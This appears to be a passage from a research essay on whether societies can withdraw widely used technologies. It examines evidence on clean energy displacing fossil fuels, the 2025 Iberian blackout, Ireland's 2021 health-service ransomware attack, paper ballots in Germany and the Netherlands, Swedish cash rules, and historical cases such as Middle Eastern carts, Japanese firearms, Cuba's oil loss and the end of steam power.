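Scholars disagree about whether clean energy has reduced fossil fuel use or only slowed its growth. The best-known estimate comes from the American sociologist Richard York in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?* (2012). He compared most of the world's countries over about 50 years, allowing for differences in income and other influences on energy demand. York found that when a country used 100 more units of clean energy than an otherwise similar country, its fossil energy use was lower by less than 25 units, compared with the 100 units expected under full displacement. For electricity alone, the difference was less than 10 units.

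One possible reason for York's low figure is that extra supply lowers the price of energy, so people use more of it. Another is that governments subsidise every source at once because they want growth. The result is a reason not to assume that each new wind farm replaces an equal amount of coal power.

York's study is weaker evidence about the present, because its data end before wind and solar became cheap. Most of the clean energy in the data came from dams and nuclear reactors. A country that expects rapid growth may build dams and coal plants at the same time, which makes it look as if the dams displaced no fossil fuels. York's adjustment for income would remove only part of that effect.

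In *More and More and More* (2024), the French historian of technology Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues that the world kept using more wood after it adopted coal, and more coal after it adopted oil, contrary to the usual account that each fuel replaced the one before. This happened partly because producing the new fuel required the old one. British coal mines around 1900 used about as much timber to prop up their tunnels as England had burned as firewood in the 1750s. The oil industry needed steel for its wells, pipelines and tankers, and steelmakers needed coal. Fressoz thinks that talk of an energy transition lets governments put off harder choices about using less energy.

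His history is persuasive about materials. Wind turbines contain a great deal of steel, most of which still comes from furnaces that burn coal. But his history mostly describes periods when nobody was trying to get rid of the older fuel. Coal companies had no reason to stop selling coal when oil arrived, and governments did not ask them to. The past is therefore good evidence that a new energy source does not remove an old one by itself, but much weaker evidence about what happens when governments tax, restrict or shut down the old one.

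DNV, which advises the energy industry, accepts in its *Chart of the month* (2026) that for most of modern history new energy sources added to old ones instead of replacing them. It argues that this pattern is now ending because clean energy has begun to take market share from fossil fuels.

The IEA estimates that solar, wind, nuclear power, electric cars and heat pumps installed since 2019 avoided more than 35 EJ of fossil fuel use in 2025, about 7% of the total. Coal accounted for 23 EJ of this, gas for 9 and oil for 3. Energy-related emissions were still 5% higher than in 2019. The estimate of avoided fuel depends on what people would have done without the new equipment, and they might have used less energy if energy had been scarcer. If the equipment displaced at most a quarter of the fossil fuel it could have replaced, which is York's upper limit, the real saving would be less than 9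 EJ.

### Electricity in 2025

Electricity provides the best evidence against York and Fressoz. According to the IEA, the world generated 872 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Generation from renewables and nuclear power grew by 895 TWh, slightly more than the total increase. Generation from coal fell by 49 TWh and from oil by 13 TWh, while generation from gas rose by 39 TWh.

In 2025, clean electricity generation grew by 895 TWh, while fossil generation fell by 23 TWh, or about 0.1%. A follower of Fressoz could reasonably say that less than 3% of the new clean electricity replaced fossil generation and the rest met new demand. A defender of renewables could reply that without them, coal and gas plants would have supplied most of that new demand. Both descriptions fit the figures, because the first compares 2025 with the year before and the second compares it with a hypothetical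 2025 without renewables.

A strong monsoon in India filled reservoirs and reduced the need for air conditioning, so Indian power stations burned less coal. But drought in Europe reduced hydropower there by about 75 TWh, more than three times the worldwide fall in fossil generation. The IEA estimates that weather overall added about 90 million tonnes to the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Favourable weather evidently does not fully explain the fall in fossil generation, which at 0.1% is too small to establish a trend.

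Simple arithmetic explains why fossil fuel use has stopped growing in electricity but not in energy as a whole. Fossil use stops rising only when clean supply grows by at least as much as total demand. If clean sources supply a share s of the total and demand grows at a rate g, clean supply must grow at a rate of about g ÷ s.

| IEA figures for 2025 | Electricity | All energy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean share the year before | 41% | 20% |
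| Growth in total demand | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Clean growth needed to stop fossil use rising | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| Actual clean growth | 7.0% | 3.8% |

Electricity and energy as a whole needed almost the same rate of clean growth, because electricity demand grew about twice as fast but clean sources already supplied about twice as large a share of it. Solar and wind power reached that rate in electricity. The clean growth rate for all energy was lower, partly because it includes wood and other biomass burned for fuel, whose use grows slowly. It also counts each unit of solar or wind power as one unit, even where that unit replaces 2.5 units of coal.

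Renewables other than hydropower added 3.3 EJ to world energy in 2025, more than any single fossil fuel, according to the Energy Institute. But oil added 2.5 EJ, gas 2.4 and coal 1.1, a combined 6 EJ and nearly twice the increase from renewables. Headlines calling renewables the largest source of new energy can therefore give too rosy an impression. The IEA puts the fossil increase at only a little over 3 EJ. The two organisations agree closely on total fossil energy but differ by a factor of almost two on how much it rose, so one year's change is weak evidence for either an optimistic or a pessimistic view.

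Opinion within the industry has shifted anyway. DieselNet quotes a comment on the previous year's statistics that renewables were adding to the energy mix rather than replacing fossil fuels. A year later, in the foreword to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the consultancy Kearney wrote that clean power "increasingly substitutes" for fossil fuels. Kearney acknowledged in the same foreword that every fossil fuel reached a record.

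### What would show displacement

The clearest evidence that the world is reversing its dependence on fossil fuels would be several years in which it used less coal, oil and gas in total while its economy and its use of energy services kept growing. Fossil fuel use has fallen before, for example in 2020, but it recovered when the pandemic eased.

Energy trends over the next few years will be unusually hard to interpret. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the agency thinks carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. But the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz has cut off oil and gas that people wanted to buy, and consumption that falls because of a shortage can rise again when supplies return. When Germany lost Russian gas, its consumption fell quickly, but the country still needed gas.

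What people buy during the crisis will be more informative than how much fuel they burn. A family that drives less because petrol is expensive can start driving again next year, but one that replaces its car with an electric model will probably not buy petrol for a decade or more. Pakistan raised solar's share of its electricity from 3% to 22% in four years, and Ember reports that the Pakistani government then cancelled shipments of liquefied gas due in 2026 and 2027. In China, petrol and diesel use had already been falling for two years before the strait closed.

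*Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?* (Boshell, 2026) reports that worries about energy security are speeding up electrification but also prolonging coal use in some places. Fossil fuels can also replace one another. When gas prices in the United States rose by half in 2025, power companies switched to coal, and the country's coal use increased by 10%. Fuel that one country stops buying also becomes cheaper for others. A fall in one fuel or one country is therefore weak evidence of declining dependence on fossil fuels unless total fossil fuel use falls too.

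In *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, Beer (2026) reports that four of the five possible futures in the IEA's latest projections show only incremental reductions in fossil fuel demand. Evans reports that renewables are set to become the world's largest energy source in the early 2040s, but the largest source can still supply well under half of the total. Equipment already in use would keep burning fuel for years regardless.

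Researchers could also repeat York's comparison with data from the past ten years. If clean energy now displaces fossil fuel, countries that added more wind and solar power should have used correspondingly less coal and gas than similar countries that added little. The comparison would need to cover heating, industry and transport as well as electricity, which now makes up about 22% of final energy. Governments at the 2026 climate conference in Turkey considered a goal of raising that share to 35% by 2035 but did not adopt it.

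## What happens when electricity or computing is withdrawn

Governments have agreed to move away from fossil fuels, but no country has chosen to give up electricity or computing. The evidence therefore comes from sudden failures and from decisions to stop using computers for a particular task.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on Monday 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their grid electricity. It was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reconstructs it second by second in its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high. Some of the generators that disconnected in southern Spain had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them pushed it higher and caused more to disconnect.

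Within 20 seconds, three groups of power plants supplying about 2,000 megawatts had disconnected. Based on Digital Substation's figures, that was only about 6% of what the two countries were using. Four seconds later, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. Automatic defences cut off customers to save the grid, but cutting demand helps when power is short and could not stop the voltage from rising.

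Engineers began the restart after 11 minutes, using hydropower stations that can start without outside electricity. According to Balkan Green Energy News, they had restored Portugal's transmission grid by 00:22 and Spain's by 04:00. The last Spanish customers got their power back later that morning.

In *When the lights went out*, Goiana-da-Silva, Madureira-Fonseca and colleagues (2025) describe the day in Portugal's health service. Several of them helped coordinate the response, and they also drew on press reports.

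| Time without power | What happened in Portugal |
|---|---|
| Minutes | Hospitals lose access to digital records, prescriptions and scans |
| 2 hours | Traffic is so bad that fuel lorries need police escorts |
| 5 hours | Major hospitals report dangerously low fuel for their generators |
| 6½ hours | The first text alerts go out and reach fewer than half of the intended people |
| 9 hours | The government declares an energy crisis and opens its strategic fuel network |
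| 13 hours onwards | Power returns across the country during the night |

Many of the fallbacks also needed electricity. Hospital generators ran on diesel, but the lorries carrying it got stuck because the traffic lights were off. Some hospitals had generators but could not provide dialysis because the pumps that supplied their water had stopped. Mobile networks worked only while their masts had battery or generator power, and callers in both countries sometimes could not reach the emergency number. Clinics without generators had to move their vaccines, in one case to a supermarket's refrigerators.

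*Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of Spain's regional ambulance services had a plan for a blackout. Some still had old VHF radios that did not depend on the mobile network, but staff rarely used them and often did not know how. This is a small example of the deskilling described earlier. Landlines had become less dependable in power cuts because phone companies were replacing copper wires with fibre.

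Generators kept scanners and medical records working in many Spanish hospitals, while hospital staff in Portugal went back to paper. Cash still worked, and González Constán (2026) argues in *How do we pay when the power goes out?*, published by Spain's central bank, that it helped people get through the day. But people needed to have it already. Carta and Moreno Azofra (2025) found in *28A* that cash withdrawals fell by 25% in the affected areas, presumably because most cash machines had no power.

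### What the blackout cost

Spain's main business lobby put the loss from the blackout at €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of a year's GDP (Insurance Journal, *Companies Count the Costs After Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2025). It expected oil refineries to need a week or more to resume full operation. The blackout also damaged some industrial ovens. The government's preliminary estimate was at most €800 million (Catalan News, *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m*, 2025). CaixaBank estimated nearly €400 million, based on its customers' spending (The Brussels Times, *Blackout cost Spain €400 million*, 2025). Its estimate is low partly because the bank assumed no losses in investment, exports or public services.

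It is fairer to compare these sums with a day's output than with a year's. Spain produces about €4.4 billion a day, so the estimates range from 9% to 36% of that. Even the lowest estimate is about three times the 3% that Hulten's theorem would predict if electricity's share of spending is the same in Spain as in the United States.

Deaths from a blackout are harder to count. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) cites eight officially reported deaths, four of them from fumes or fires linked to improvised light, heat or power. It also compares total deaths with the number expected from past years, the weather and the season. Spain had 167 more deaths than expected over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, while Portugal had no clear increase. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the excess deaths in Spain.

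Over the whole week, the Spanish increase was no longer distinguishable from chance. One possible reason is that the blackout killed very frail people who would otherwise have died a few days later. In an earlier study, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated a similar figure of 147, but their range included zero. They also found several comparable rises in earlier years without a blackout. The true toll was probably well above eight, but the evidence for any particular number is weak.

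### The attack on Ireland's health service

The Irish case involved one organisation and lasted far longer. The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, with about 4,000 sites and 70,000 computers and other devices. On 18 March 2021 an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. The attackers spent eight weeks moving through the network, then on 14 May launched ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. They demanded almost $20 million, which the HSE refused to pay.

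PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the board of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), reports that the attack encrypted about 80% of the HSE's systems. The HSE switched off the rest to contain the damage. Staff immediately lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email, networked telephones and payroll. More than half of Ireland's hospitals cancelled at least some outpatient appointments.

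Radiotherapy stopped at all five public centres. It was especially vulnerable because its departments had largely stopped using paper. The HSE had to arrange for private hospitals to treat urgent patients. Other departments offered a reduced service. Hospitals could still take X-rays, but staff could not see a patient's earlier images or send new ones elsewhere.

Staff used pen and paper, fax machines and mobile phones, and met in person. PwC concluded that the parts of the service that still relied on paper records were arguably the best equipped to carry on. Elsewhere, paper was slower and less safe. Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), notes that blood tests took longer and that staff may have left out information because no computer prompted them for it. *A resilient workforce* concludes that staff efforts made up for the system's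 lack of resilience, but put a heavy strain on people already worn out by the pandemic.

On 20 May the attackers posted a link to a key that unlocked the HSE's files. Rebuilding from backups, many of them on tape, would have taken much longer. Even with the key, the HSE had restored only about half of its applications a month after the attack, and it did not reach 99% until 21 September, 130 days after the attack. Staff then had to type in the paper records that had piled up, and some data was permanently lost.

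The direct cost to the HSE in 2021 was about €51 million. That figure excludes the independently run public hospitals and the extra hours staff worked, which nobody costed. By June 2025 the HSE had spent €102 million on cybersecurity in response to the attack (HSE, 2025), and an early plan for the full programme came to €657 million over seven years. It had also written to 90,936 people affected, and about 620 of them who sued were each to be offered €750, according to RTÉ's *HSE begins offering compensation to victims of cyberattack*.

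Neither PwC nor the auditor estimated how many patients died or became sicker because of the attack. The pandemic was also causing cancellations, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the attack. The attack probably harmed some patients. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes five Irish cancer patients whose radiotherapy was interrupted by the attack, and such interruptions can give a tumour time to regrow.

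### Why outages are a poor guide to giving something up

A sudden failure does more harm than a planned exit because nobody has prepared for it. The HSE had no plan for losing all its computers and no list of which systems to restore first. With five years' notice, it could have printed records, hired clerks and taught younger staff to work from paper charts. Spain's ambulance crews could have practised with the old radios. The Irish units that still used paper coped best, and they were the closest example in either case to a prepared withdrawal.

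Much of the harm from a permanent loss also doesn't show up in a short failure, because people can live off stocks and put things off. Batteries, diesel and chilled food lasted for some or all of the blackout, but they would not have lasted a month. Spaniards did much of their missed shopping later. Carta and Moreno Azofra found that card spending was 14% above normal the next day and 37% above the day after, although the recovery was weaker in CaixaBank's data. A hospital can postpone a hip operation for a week with little harm, but it can't postpone all operations permanently.

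Outside help also matters. Irish doctors had working mobile phones, and the HSE sent urgent cancer patients to private hospitals with working radiotherapy machines. The HSE could not have sent them there for treatment if computing had disappeared everywhere.

Multiplying the business lobby's one-day estimate by 365 would suggest that a year without electricity costs Spain about a third of its output. That number means very little because it ignores two effects. Over a year, people would have time to adapt, which would reduce the losses, but they would also use up all the fuel, medicine and food stocks that made one day bearable, which would increase them. There is no reason to think these effects cancel out.

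The people in charge did not respond to either failure by reducing their dependence on the technology. ENTSO-E's panel recommended better voltage control. PwC called the paper records helpful during the attack but also saw them as a sign of how much modernisation the health service still needed. The HSE has since expanded its security office from five staff to just over 50. These responses are sensible when the technology's benefits far outweigh the harm from occasional failures, but they mean that even a severe failure may do little to prompt people to withdraw the technology.

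### Paper ballots in the Netherlands and Germany

Voting is one of the few jobs from which governments have deliberately removed computers. By 2006 most Dutch voters used electronic machines that kept no paper record of each vote, many of them made by the Dutch company Nedap. That year a campaign group called "We don't trust voting computers" showed that it could tamper with the machines. Radio signals from some of them could also reveal how a person had voted. The government imposed a moratorium, according to EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany*. In 2008 it withdrew approval from the paperless machines and rejected a plan to develop new ones (The Brad Blog's *German High Court* (2009)), and voters went back to marking paper with a red pencil.

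Germany had adopted voting machines less widely. About two million people, roughly 4% of those who voted, used Nedap machines in the 2005 federal election. Two voters challenged the result. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* that the use of the machines had been unconstitutional, but it let the election stand.

The court held that citizens in a democracy hand power to parliament by voting, so they must be able to check for themselves that the vote was carried out properly. Any citizen must be able to follow the essential steps "reliably and without special expert knowledge". People can watch the ballot box and the count when votes are on paper, but a voter using a Nedap machine saw only a message that the vote had been registered, and a recount would have read the same memory again. The court's reasoning did not depend on anyone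 having tampered with the machines.

The government argued that official testing, seals and secure storage made fraud no more likely than with paper ballots. The court replied that these measures did not let citizens check the count themselves. Even publishing the software would not be enough, since only specialists could judge it. Mistakes could also spread further than in a hand count, because one faulty program can affect every machine that runs it.

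The court then considered the machines' benefits. They prevented accidentally spoiled ballots and counting errors, but a machine that also produced a paper record could do the same. They were faster, but the constitution does not require a result soon after the polls close, and hand counts already produced a preliminary one within hours. The court had accepted a looser check on postal voting because postal voting helps more people to vote, but it found no comparable reason to accept one for the machines.

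The judgment still allowed voting machines that print a slip for the voter to check, and scanners that read paper ballots. Yet Germans have not been able to use voting machines in a federal election since 2005, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines*. A machine that needs paper as well presumably saves too little work to be worth buying. Similarly, mechanical voting machines, permitted from 1961, never caught on because they cost a lot to buy, store and transport and saved little time.

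A more secure machine might have satisfied the Dutch critics who worried about tampering, but it would not have satisfied the German court unless ordinary people could check its results. A requirement like the court's protects the older method even as the technology improves.

### Cash in Sweden

Sweden has kept digital payments but intervened before cash disappeared. Many Swedes have not handled a banknote in years, and few shops or restaurants take them, according to RTÉ. Businesses could generally refuse cash, but since 1 July 2026 a law has required food shops and pharmacies to accept it, with some exceptions (Riksbank's *Can shops refuse to accept cash?*).

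According to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025*, the cash requirement proposed by the official inquiry would cover essential goods and public charges such as health care fees. It would apply only to larger companies, and only at staffed tills between 06.00 and 20.00. The central bank said it supported the proposal because some people cannot pay any other way and the country needs a means of payment that works in a crisis. It has also advised households to keep 1,000 kronor (about €93) per adult at home, enough for a week's essentials. Spain's blackout supports that advice, since cash helped mainly those who already had it.

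A legal duty to accept cash does not guarantee that people can get any. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) reports that problems with the main network of cash machines made cash much harder to get for several months in 2025. Banks still met their legal target for access to withdrawals throughout, so a fallback that hardly anyone uses can evidently deteriorate without official measures showing it. The Riksbank wants stricter rules on which withdrawal points banks may count.

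### What made these choices possible

An official can say exactly what a ballot or a banknote has to do, so the way people vote or pay for groceries can be changed without affecting most other work. Changing how a hospital keeps its records affects much more, because laboratories, pharmacies, wards and payroll all use the same systems.

The older method had also survived. Most German voters had never stopped using paper, and anyone who can read and add can learn to count ballots in an evening. Sweden still had tills, banknotes and a central bank to issue them. If it had passed the same law after the last cash depots closed, it would have had to rebuild a whole supply chain.

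Counting by hand and paying in cash were also only slightly worse than the electronic methods. A hand count takes volunteers a few hours every few years, and paying in cash takes a little longer than tapping a card. Irish hospitals could return to paper too, but it made care slower and riskier every day, so they abandoned it as soon as the computers worked.

Computers were more convenient than the alternatives in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, and even a small advantage is a reason to keep them unless something outweighs it. In Germany, a constitutional principle outweighed convenience. In the Netherlands it was the security and secrecy of the vote, and in Sweden it was access to food and medicine in an emergency.

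These are easy cases, and they offer little evidence about how a country could give up computing altogether. They show that a general-purpose technology can be removed from one function while staying in use everywhere else, which may matter for AI too. German and Dutch officials still use computers to keep the electoral roll and add up the totals from polling stations. Swedish shops that must take banknotes ring up the sale on an electronic till, and their customers get the notes from a computerised cash machine.

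## Historical cases of abandoning a widely used technology

Germany and the Netherlands took computers out of polling stations but kept them everywhere else. People who believe that a society can give up a whole technology usually cite older cases, most often the disappearance of carts from the Middle East, Japan's retreat from firearms and Cuba's loss of Soviet oil. The end of the steam engine belongs with these because it shows how general-purpose technologies normally fall out of use. The cases differ in how general the technology was, who decided to drop it, what replaced it, whether users lost the service it provided and whether the change lasted.

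### Carts and camels in the Middle East

Carts, wagons and chariots were common in the ancient Middle East. According to Columbia News' *Professor’s Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels*, they disappeared between about 200 and 500 AD and in most areas did not return until after 1800. The historian Richard Bulliet began to suspect this when he could not remember seeing a word for "wagon" or "axle" in any medieval Arabic text. He argued in *Why They Lost The Wheel* (1973), and at greater length in his book *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975), that people gave up carts because camels were cheaper.

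A pack camel carries 300 to 500 pounds about 20 miles a day, no faster than an ox cart. It eats desert plants that farmers have no other use for, and nomads bred the camels. A saddle also needed much less wood than a wagon, which mattered in a region that had lost most of its trees.

Bulliet's main evidence on cost is the Roman emperor Diocletian's edict of 301 AD, which set maximum prices. It allowed 20 denarii a mile for a wagon carrying 1,200 Roman pounds and 8 denarii for a camel carrying 600. Two camels could therefore move the wagon's load for 16 denarii a mile, 20% less.

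People had domesticated camels thousands of years earlier, so Bulliet also had to explain why carts lasted so long. He thinks the empires of the region had forced camel breeders to stay in the desert. A better saddle and a long lance then made the nomads strong enough to take over the desert trade routes, and they gradually settled among farmers. A farmer could now rent a camel from a neighbour when he had something to move, and wagon makers lost their customers. *Land Transportation* adds that Arab camel breeders deliberately used their lower costs to drive carters and wheelwrights out of business.

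The camel was an improvement for long-distance merchants. In an interview, *Camel Caravans as a Mode of Production in Postclassical Afro-Eurasia* (Castro and Yazdani, 2023), Bulliet says that moving a ton of goods the thousand miles from Baghdad to Nishapur would have taken 33 porters, 16 donkeys with four drivers, or six camels with one man to lead them.

Villagers did less well, because without handcarts or wheelbarrows they could bring home from town only what they could carry or load on a donkey. Bulliet suspects that the gap in possessions between villagers and city people was wider than in Europe or China. Giving up wheeled transport had saved merchants a fifth of their costs, but he also thinks the region lost out a thousand years later, when it missed the improvements in wheeled vehicles that began with European carriages in the sixteenth century.

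The evidence for this is thin. The edict lists legal maximum prices for the whole empire, so it is a better guide to what officials thought reasonable than to what merchants in Syria paid. The dates rest heavily on the absence of certain words from texts. The French traveller Volney reported finding no carts in Syria, but he was there in the 1780s.

Castro and Yazdani call Bulliet's book controversial, although they accept its main claim. Later evidence contradicts one of his supporting arguments. He believed that even a horse could not pull a heavy load in an ancient harness, but the French researcher Jean Spruytte later built copies of these harnesses and found that they worked well. This weakens Bulliet's account of why nobody hitched camels to wagons, but it does not affect the comparison of prices.

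Bulliet is more convincing when he rejects the usual explanation for the disappearance of carts, that Roman roads had decayed. People build roads for wheels, so the roads may have decayed because the carts had gone. Pioneers also crossed North America in wagons without paved roads.

The abandonment was also only partial. Potters kept their wheels and Syrian farmers kept their waterwheels. Carts survived in Central Asia, where harnesses were better, and in places where camels did not thrive, such as Iran's Caspian coast. In the eleventh century Turkish migrants brought some wagons back to the Middle East, but camels still cost less. By then city streets had steps, sharp corners and passages two feet wide, which must have made wheels even less attractive.

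Camels kept most of their transport work until motor vehicles arrived, and they remained useful as a fallback for a while afterwards. When tyres ran short in the Second World War, the oil company Aramco used camels in place of trucks.

### Firearms in Japan

Japanese smiths were copying European matchlock guns by 1545, and by the 1590s gunners made up about 30% of the army Japan sent to invade Korea. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". An essay on the Nippon Foundation's website recommends Japan's example as a model for controlling nuclear weapons.

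Historians of Japan reject Perrin's account. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their findings from Japanese archives. In 1588 the ruler Hideyoshi ordered farmers to hand over their weapons, including guns, but in practice his officials were mostly interested in swords and who could wear them in public, because a sword marked its owner as a member of the warrior class.

Farmers kept guns to hunt and to scare boar and deer away from their crops. In 1687 farmers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the local warriors had 200. In 1745 the 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns, and by 1836 they had 586. After a large uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, and his successor returned them within about a year.

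Domains registered these guns, and villages decided who could use them. One man lost his permission because his neighbours thought him selfish. Lords and farmers also had an informal understanding that lords would not fire on protesting farmers and that farmers would use their guns in a protest only to send signals. Enomoto concludes that the Japanese restrained violence without getting rid of the weapons.

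Perrin was right that gun production declined. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, reports that gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653. The paper gives two figures for the years around 1700, about 500 and fewer than 50, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Gun design also hardly changed, and the Japanese went on using matchlocks although they had known about flintlocks since 1643. Despite the fall in production, an estimated 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in circulation.

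Guns declined in Japan in large part because the country had no serious civil conflict for two centuries after the uprising of 1637–38, so armies had little need for new ones. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who had won the civil wars, also licensed gunsmiths to prevent regional lords from rearming.

Isolation made these limits much easier to keep. By 1639 the shoguns had closed the country to most foreign trade, which stopped lords from importing guns, and no foreign army came to exploit Japan's outdated ones. Western warships ended this isolation in the 1850s, and the long peace ended soon after. *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* (Howell, 2024) describes the first large-scale conflict in two centuries and the new technologies that came with it. A country with armed neighbours could not safely have let its weapons stagnate for so long.

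Japan did later take most guns out of civilian hands, but Enomoto traces this to the American-led occupation after 1945. By the end of March 1946, the police had collected about 396,000 rifles, 384,000 hunting guns and 898,000 swords. The general ban, which exempts licensed hunters, has lasted 80 years. This is a much better example of a lasting political withdrawal than the one Perrin chose. But it took a foreign army to impose the ban, the police and armed forces still have guns, and guns have only a few uses.

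### Cuba without Soviet oil

Oil, unlike the gun, is used in almost every sector, and Cuba lost much of its supply and had no equally good replacement. Deliveries from Russia fell from 13.3 million tons in 1989 to 1.8 million in 1992. According to Ecosur's *When the Flow of Oil Stopped*, the country's total oil supply fell by more than 50%. By official figures, which probably understate the damage, the economy shrank by 35% between 1989 and 1993. Fidel Castro's government called these years the "Special Period in Peacetime".

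During Cuba's economic crisis in the 1990s, some blackouts lasted up to 20 hours a day. In early 1993, nearly half of Havana's 1,200 buses stood idle because they needed parts. The government had distributed almost 700,000 bicycles by 1994, and Ecosur credits them with getting workers to their factories through the worst of the crisis. Farmers returned to machetes and ox-drawn ploughs, and people in cities planted hundreds of gardens, some on vacant lots. One of the best-known urban farmers said Cubans would have starved if they hadn't gone organic, according to *How Cubans Health Improved When Their Economy Collapsed*.

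Cubans still went hungry. In surveys in Havana and Cienfuegos, people ate 2,899 kilocalories a day in 1988 and 1,863 in 1993, a fall of 36% (*Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans*). Farm output was 54% lower in 1994 than in 1989, according to SourceWatch's *Special Period in Time of Peace*, a wiki page and therefore a weaker source. Oxen and gardens evidently replaced only part of what tractors, fertiliser and imported food had provided.

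Cubans lost 4 to 5 kg on average during the crisis because they ate less and walked or cycled more. Deaths from diabetes then halved between 1996 and 2002, and deaths from heart disease fell by about a third, according to a summary by Woodruff Lab of research by Manuel Franco and colleagues. But vitamin deficiencies caused anaemia and an epidemic of optic neuropathy, a nerve disease that damages sight. Tuberculosis also became more common.

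It is impossible to say how much of the hardship came from losing oil. *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances* notes that Cuba had imported about half of its food, that its foreign trade fell by 80%, and that the United States tightened its sanctions in the same years. A country that lost only its oil could have bought food abroad. Cuba also always had some oil, so its experience could equally understate the hardship of giving up oil completely.

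Cubans returned to oil when they could get it. The economy began to recover in the mid-1990s, and from late 2000 Venezuela supplied subsidised oil in exchange for medical services, according to Cuba Platform's *The Special Period*. People exercised less and eventually ate more than they had before the crisis. From 2002 the death rate from diabetes rose by 49%, which reversed much of the earlier improvement.

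Cuba lost its oil supply again in January 2026, when a US blockade cut off its main suppliers, Venezuela and Mexico (Human Rights Watch, *Where the third floor used to be*, 2026). The country produces only 40% of the fuel it needs (Rodriguez, *Cuba plunged into 3rd nationwide blackout in 2 weeks*, 2026). By July public transport had largely stopped and hospitals had cancelled tens of thousands of operations. AFP's *Del tractor al buey* (2026) describes a farmer who had been awarded a tractor but was ploughing with oxen again.

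The experience of the 1990s does not seem to have left Cuba well prepared. Coto (2026) visited Las Minas, a town with 65 farmers and only 18 oxen. One farmer there needed at least three days to clear land that had taken 15 minutes with machinery. A charity had paid for a solar irrigation system for his farm, but he had no petrol to set it up. This is only one town, and nobody has published a national count of oxen, but the shortage is what one would expect if people stop maintaining a fallback once fuel becomes cheap.

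Cubans have some alternatives they lacked in the 1990s. Reuters' *Cubans turn to electric vehicles as US tightens oil blockade* (2026) reports that electric vehicles have helped people get around. But the vehicles need charging, and by July some homes were going 70 hours without power. *Cubans struggle with ongoing fuel shortages and blackouts* (Peralta, 2026) reports that the shortages were still getting worse in November.

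### The end of the steam engine

Steam engines once pumped mines, drove mills, pulled trains and powered ships. Railways alone were so important that they made up nine of the 11 companies in the first Dow Jones share index in 1884. Steam engines now do almost none of this work. Electric motors replaced them in factories, and diesel engines, petrol engines and electric motors replaced them in transport.

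American railways replaced steam locomotives with diesels quickly. They had almost 40,000 steam locomotives at the end of the Second World War and had retired nearly all of them by 1960. Steam locomotives needed hours to heat up, frequent stops for water and heavy maintenance. Diesels needed much less of each, so owners had good reason to switch, and passengers lost little.

Governments have sometimes hurried the replacement of a technology. Britain's state railway decided in 1955 to replace steam with diesel and electric trains, but it kept building steam locomotives until 1960. It retired the last one it built, *Evening Star*, after only five years and ended regular steam services in 1968. The exit from steam was deliberate and lasting, but the wasted equipment made it expensive. It was possible because better alternatives were already on sale.

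Britain lost some of the skills needed to build steam locomotives after its railways stopped using them. British enthusiasts who completed a new main-line steam locomotive in 2008 had to order its boiler from Germany because no British firm could make one.

Coal and nuclear power stations still boil water to turn turbines, and steam turbines generate about half of the world's electricity. Many of the electric motors that replaced steam engines therefore run partly on electricity generated from steam. Diesel engines moved railways and ships from coal to oil. Replacing steam engines left societies at least as dependent on mechanical power as before, and usually more so.

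### How the cases compare

| | Carts in the Middle East | Guns in Japan, 1600s to 1850s | Oil in Cuba, 1990s | Steam engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Cheaper alternative | Political decision, helped by peace | Forced loss | Succession |
| How general? | One function in many trades | A few functions | General-purpose | General-purpose |
| Who decided? | Merchants and farmers | Shoguns and lords | Foreign suppliers | Owners, sometimes governments |
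| What took over? | Pack camels | Little; armies needed fewer guns | Oxen, bicycles and manual labour | Motors and diesel or petrol engines |
| Did users lose the service? | Partly, in villages | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Did it last? | Over 1,000 years in most areas | Guns never went away | No | Yes |

None of these cases was a deliberate, lasting exit from a general-purpose technology without an equal substitute. Japan kept its guns, and better technologies replaced steam. Cuba lost its oil involuntarily and later regained a supply. Merchants gave up carts to save money, and carts were a less general technology than steam or oil.

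The Old Order Amish, a Christian community of about 400,000 people in North America, probably come closer. For roughly a century most of them have refused to own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid, and they accept real inconvenience as a result. But they made these rules before their farms depended on either technology. They also live among people who use both. They hire drivers, buy factory-made tools and go to modern hospitals, so their example is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone made the same choice.

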